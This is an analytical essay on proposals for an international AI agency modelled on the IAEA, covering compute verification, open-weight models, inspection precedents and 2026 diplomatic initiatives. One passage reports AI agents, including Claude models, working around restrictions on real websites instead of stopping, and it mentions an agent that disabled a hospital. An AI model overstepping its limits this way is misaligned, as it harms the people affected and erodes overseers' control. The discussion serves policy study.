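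Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If a treaty forbade a kind of training that needs 10,000 of these chips, a secret site for it would be about large enough to see from space. If better methods then cut the requirement to 1,000 chips, the site would need about one megawatt and would be much harder to tell from an ordinary building. Eight kilograms of plutonium will still be a significant quantity in ten years, while the equivalent amount of computing is likely to keep shrinking. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites will fail before the other controls do. If new chips were fully tracked, however, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began.

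Chip controls also leave researchers free to improve data and algorithms, and those improvements lower the threshold. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore examines how governments could verify limits on research itself. Researchers need computing power to test new ideas, and few people can advance the frontier, so an inspectorate could monitor both. The paper also predicts that AI will automate research, which would make monitoring people less useful.

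Downloadable models pose a different problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can copy the model and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train, and no inspector can recall it. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best closed ones by about three months. An agency that waited for a dangerous ability to appear in a closed model would therefore have about three months before people could download a model with a similar ability. Limits on training could take effect earlier, because downloadable models also have to be trained somewhere. But these limits would work only if the states where that training happens, including China, had joined the agency.

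The nuclear comparison is therefore most useful for a danger that Chesterman considered distant in 2021, a very capable system that people cannot control. It is much less useful for his other concerns. Counting chips in data centres would not reveal whether a drone waits for human approval, and an anonymous agent may run on rented or ordinary computers. For these concerns, Afina and Lewis are probably right that IAEA-style safeguards would not work.

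### What inspectors have achieved

The agency Chesterman proposed in 2021 would have a governing board like the IAEA's. He wants the agency to be an expert body that involves industry, academics and activists, but he thinks it can have "teeth" only if it rests on the public authority of states. Wasil and colleagues count 35 states on the IAEA's board, 13 of which hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which its founders modelled on the IAEA, has a 41-member council, with some seats reserved for the leading chemical producers in each region. An AI agency on the same pattern would let the United States and China help judge their own compliance.

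In the IAEA's best-known case, an Iranian opposition group, rather than the agency's inspectors, revealed in 2002 that Iran had begun a secret nuclear programme around the end of the 1990s. The agency then inspected, found that Iran had broken its obligations, and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to limits and closer monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was still complying. Iran gradually stopped complying as American sanctions returned.

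In September 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its members that the agency had had to withdraw its inspectors from Iran. It had verified nothing on the ground there for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power station in June, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

The OPCW has a stronger power on paper. At a member's request, it can send inspectors into another member state at twelve hours' notice, and that state may not refuse. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 but did not cooperate with investigators, who found that it kept using the weapons. The organisation suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Russia vetoed action in the Security Council, and as of 2024, according to Wasil and colleagues, almost nobody had been held accountable for the attacks.

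Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception, and think the agency helped to reverse several weapons programmes. Their view is compatible with the cases above. Inspectors have been good at establishing facts once they know where to look and can get in, but what happened next depended on the great powers. This weakness would be worse in an AI agency, because the states most likely to break its rules might include the ones with vetoes.

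Grossi himself is sceptical about extending the idea to AI. In July 2026 he said that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance, because nobody could lump together developments in Russia, China and the United States and pretend to manage them. RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) reported this as opposition to global control of AI. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Гросси сомневается в возможности глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), based on the same interview, used the milder word "doubts".

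Grossi's remarks count less against the 2021 agency than the first headline suggests. Like him, Chesterman thought comprehensive global regulation unrealistic, and Grossi favours some common criteria and "certain minimum guarantees" from the leading companies. Grossi also wants final decisions to stay with humans, as RIA Novosti's *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком* (2026) reported the next day. The two differ mainly over whom to deal with. Grossi would work with AI companies as the IAEA works with Rosatom, but Rosatom belongs to the Russian state, and most leading AI companies are not state-owned.

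### Agreement without a Hiroshima

Chesterman concedes much of the critics' case in his conclusion. Nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and particular materials, while AI is "an amorphous term" with very wide applications. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and he expected weaponized AI to be neither. That expectation now looks right for drones and malicious software, but too pessimistic for training the largest models.

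Chesterman thought the biggest difference was political. When Eisenhower spoke in 1953, people were still feeling the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI posed no such threat in 2021 and had produced no comparable evidence of its destructive power, so he expected meaningful global agreement to be difficult.

There is more evidence now, though none of it is on that scale. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal. Together with the OpenAI breaches in Australia, these incidents show AI agents exceeding their limits outside the laboratory, whereas Chesterman could cite only computer viruses. But few people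 outside the field would have felt any harm from these incidents.

That matters if Wilkinson and colleagues are right that a crisis may make agreement possible. They mean rare, highly visible shocks that concentrate harm and hold public attention long enough to overcome vetoes. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to a new Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks, and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 led to stronger national cyber authorities. The Covid-19 pandemic did far more damage but produced a disjointed response, so the size of a disaster does not determine how governments respond. Wilkinson and colleagues find that crises lead to better rules where institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. They therefore want governments to draft treaties with agreed red lines in advance, give AI safety institutes formal roles in an emergency, and prepare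 ways to shut models down.

Chesterman ends with a similar warning that, after a first true AI emergency, states would have to build institutions quickly to prevent a second. Nuclear history gives little reason to expect them to manage it. The 1946 plan failed even after Hiroshima, and the IAEA was not founded until twelve years after the bombing. That delay was tolerable partly because few countries could build nuclear weapons in the meantime. Governments would have much less time after an AI disaster, because downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones.

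## Later proposals for international AI institutions

Chesterman's 2021 agency is one of many proposed international bodies for AI. The Institute for Law and AI's review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals and sorts them into seven models: scientific consensus, political consensus, coordination of national policies, enforcement of standards or restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and the sharing of benefits. Chesterman's agency falls under enforcement, as do most other versions of an "IAEA for AI". Two of these go further than his proposal. One is a UN-backed control agency that Turchin and others call "functionally equivalent to a world government". The other, by Nindler, takes its mission almost word for word from the IAEA's Statute and could in extreme cases rely on force under the Security Council's powers.

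Proposals based on the same institutional model can still differ in what they would control, which states would have to join, and what would happen to a state that refused, though few include a good way to deal with refusal.

### Inspectors or trade barriers

In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The authority they proposed could inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system. It would have more direct power over companies than the IAIA proposed in 2021 but would deal only with the most capable systems. It would probably not cover autonomous weapons or the fairly ordinary agent that disabled the hospital. It would need the consent of the states where the leading developers work, chiefly the United States and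 China. If either refused, it could veto any Security Council attempt to compel it.

Some critics think an agency like this would be undesirable even if states agreed to it. Howard, cited in *International AI Institutions*, argues that central control over frontier AI would favour already powerful laboratories and malicious actors willing to steal models. Altman's proposals seem to have become more modest. In a July 2026 article, he called for a "simple framework" that included a US-led forum of governments and technical experts. Chesterman and Hall (2026) point out in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that his article never mentions the UN.

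In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) draw on aviation for a more developed answer to governments that refuse to cooperate. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, but it cannot ground those airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban the airlines of a country that falls short, so any government that wants its airlines to fly to America has a reason to meet the standards.

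Their scheme would begin with states that already regulate AI at home. These states would agree on minimum standards and found an International AI Organization, which would certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies. To earn a certificate, a state would have to adopt the standards in law and show that it could enforce them. In one version, it would license

- the development and deployment of any model that took more than a set amount of computing to train, for example 10²⁴ operations, a figure regulators would adjust over time;
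- the companies that train models on a large scale;
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips, which would have to turn away unlicensed companies and projects.

Certified states would then ban imports of products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They would also stop exporting advanced chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. After some lead time, a state would have to write both bans into law to keep its certificate.

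This last condition is meant to stop states leaving enforcement to others. Suppose state A, home of the firm whose agent disabled the hospital, refused to license its AI developers. A would lose its certificate, its firms would lose customers abroad, and its data centres would lose their supply of foreign chips. A third state might prefer to keep trading with A while others bore the cost of the bans, but it would then lose its own certificate. Governments usually have to coordinate to punish a state that breaks an agreement, whereas under this arrangement they would punish it unless they coordinated to avoid doing so.

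The scheme also protects commercial secrets better than international inspection would, because national regulators would deal with the companies. A state without enough experts could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf. But the threat is weaker if the certified market is small. Trager and colleagues accept that if a key state left, others might follow and reduce the scheme to a weaker, voluntary version. The United States and China have the largest AI industries and big markets at home, so they would probably lose the least by refusing. A coalition without them might still have some leverage if it included the Netherlands, where ASML makes its chip-making machines. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which AI system had helped to make a product. And the scheme covers only civilian AI, so it excludes the autonomous weapons in Chesterman's main red line.

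### Several institutions instead of one

*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, says that the search for a single institution had faded by March 2024. It instead predicts a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with different members and no central authority. Climate change is already governed this way, through a UN convention, a scientific panel, several funds and smaller clubs of states. For AI, the main tasks would be to build scientific understanding, set standards, share benefits and protect collective security.

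Governments could start on these jobs without a treaty and choose different partners for each. They might also duplicate one another's work or leave gaps that nobody was responsible for. A state that disliked one body's rules could turn to another or found a rival, so refusing to comply would be easier than under any of the enforcement proposals. The paper cites cyberspace as a warning of how badly disagreement between major powers can fragment such a system.

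The UN's Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts, also assumed in its interim report of December 2023 that there would be several institutions. Chesterman was the body's Principal Researcher when it prepared its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024). In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), he recounts the body's finding that all seven G7 members had joined every prominent international AI governance effort it examined, while more than a hundred other states had joined none. The final report recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, but not an agency. It left open the possibility of a stronger institution, with powers of verification and enforcement, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

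The UN has since created both bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give all countries the same evidence, and it was due to present a preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. allAfrica (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres opened the Dialogue by calling for far-reaching worldwide controls. The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary in September. Protecting children was among the recurring themes.

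Every country has a seat at the Dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that this gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also creates its main difficulty, because so many governments may agree only on the least demanding position. The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can impose requirements on states or companies.

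### From rival states to private power

Chesterman still defended the 2021 version in *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a 2023 essay for Just Security. He repeated its bargain and its red lines, and noted that Altman and Guterres had endorsed the general idea. But he now thought that perhaps the greatest problem was that international organizations are badly suited to direct participation by companies and often vehemently oppose it. Industry produced all but three of the dozens of significant AI models released in 2022, and hired about 70 per cent of new PhDs in AI, compared with 20 per cent two decades earlier.

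He argued that the actors best placed to regulate AI are the least inclined to do it, while the ones keenest on regulation have the least power to bring it about. He saw two possible solutions, to "broaden the table or shrink the companies". Breaking up the companies would fit existing institutions better, but he thought that only China had managed it, with consequences that the US or the EU might not accept.

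In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review of three books on technology and power, Chesterman suggested that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, rather than between East and West or North and South. He compared today's technology companies to the East India Company, which once controlled half of global trade and had its own army. Today's companies have nothing like that economic or military power, but he thought their cultural and political influence was arguably greater. He acknowledged that some authoritarian governments use AI companies to strengthen their own power.

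This change of view affects how much an agency depends on rival states joining. It can do little until they join if the main danger comes from their rivalry, but if the main problem is that most governments are too weak to supervise companies, it can be useful as soon as it strengthens some of them.

Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who had also been involved in the UN Advisory Body, drew that conclusion on 6 July 2026, the day the Geneva Dialogue opened. They called for a blueprint for an IAIA, using the same name as in 2021 for a very different agency. It would gather evidence, support common standards and help governments build expertise. It could also give a global home to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which national AI institutes already develop shared tests.

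| | 2021 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Uphold a few red lines and spread useful AI in return | Reduce risks and share AI's benefits more fairly |
| **Powers** | Set safety standards, help trace "rogue" systems, receive emergency warnings; states enforce the red lines | Maintain evidence, support standards and incident reporting, build governments' capacity; no licensing of every model |
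| **Members** | States worldwide, with a smaller governing board; industry, academics and activists contribute | At first, a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society and companies |
| **Legal basis** | An intergovernmental agency like the IAEA, which implies a treaty | No universal treaty at the start |
| **United States and China** | Must accept the red lines for these to work; may receive privileges | "Indispensable in the long run", but unable to hold up the start |

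The agency proposed in 2026 could begin work much sooner than one modelled on the IAEA, because it needs no agreement on what counts as weaponization and no method for inspecting AI systems. Neither the United States nor China could stop it by staying out. It would also do more for governments with few experts of their own. Chesterman and Hall expect many of these governments to import rules and tools they had no part in designing.

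The proposal in the 2026 article drops the bargain, because states would get expertise and a fairer share of the gains without having to renounce anything. It also names no red lines. The article is a short newspaper piece, and a full blueprint might restore both. As it stands, a state that refused to join would face no penalty. Shared incident reports might have warned the hospital in state B about the agent sooner, but the agency could not have made state A supervise the firm.

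In 2021 Chesterman criticized existing bodies for having neither strong rules nor worldwide membership, but his proposed agency would also start without them. He could reply that the IAEA also acquired its powers gradually. It adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, four years after its founding, and gained its widest inspection powers only in 1997. Some of the critics in *International AI Institutions* argue, however, that AI is developing too fast for an agency to grow that slowly.

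Letting companies join also brings back Chesterman's earlier worry about regulatory capture. He and Hall want companies to be "part of the conversation, but not owners of it", but do not explain how votes or funding would ensure this. Chowdhury's proposal, also in the review, is more specific. AI companies would fund the body without conditions and advise it, but the body would make binding decisions independently and could halt the use of a model.

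### Where governments stood in late 2026

The idea of an agency gained support from heads of government in September 2026, when leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Finnish president's office. It asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Verification goes beyond the tasks Chesterman and Hall had listed two months earlier. The leaders committed only to exploring the idea, although *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) described their statement as a call for binding oversight.

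Neither the United States nor China was an original signatory. Chesterman and Hall had hoped middle powers would lead, and Germany, Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates signed. Britain, France, Japan, India, South Korea and Switzerland were also on their list but did not sign.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked governments at the UN on 26 September to consider a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention sets out general principles and creates institutions, leaving detailed obligations for later, as the UN climate convention did. He said the world might also need a body with some of the functions of the IAEA or the International Telecommunication Union. He thought it was too late to ask for a halt to AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

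Others made the nuclear comparison more directly. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW), argued in TIME that governments have managed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI (*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026). Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga for UN Secretary-General, wanted AI regulated like nuclear weapons. According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she considered an agreement between the United States and China essential and described herself as a very good friend of President Donald Trump. She acknowledged that the Security Council was paralysed, but did not commit to changing which states have a veto.

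The Paris Declaration of 9 November is closer to the coalition that Chesterman and Hall had in mind, because nine companies signed it alongside nine governments, including those of Britain, France and Japan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results. Developers promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", which would not include copies that other people have downloaded. The declaration creates no agency. The signatories agreed to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help with sharing reports of serious incidents.

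Guterres had supported the OpenAI founders' proposal in 2023. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) notes that he was about to leave office and that the UN had not yet chosen his successor. The summit concentrated on access to AI. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Poorer states would receive the access to technology in Chesterman's 2021 bargain without having to accept the restrictions on its use. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must also reach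 the companies that build AI, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

In September, American technology executives hosted by Trump agreed to a voluntary code of conduct. Under the accord, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The accord was not a treaty and gave foreign governments no right to inspect the companies.

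The United States also announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In an emergency, such a channel could serve the two countries as the agency Chesterman proposed in 2021 was meant to serve all countries. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

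Britain hopes to bring the United States and China into a wider agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Both countries belong to the G20, so they would be in the negotiations from the start, but either could block the result because the G20 works by consensus.
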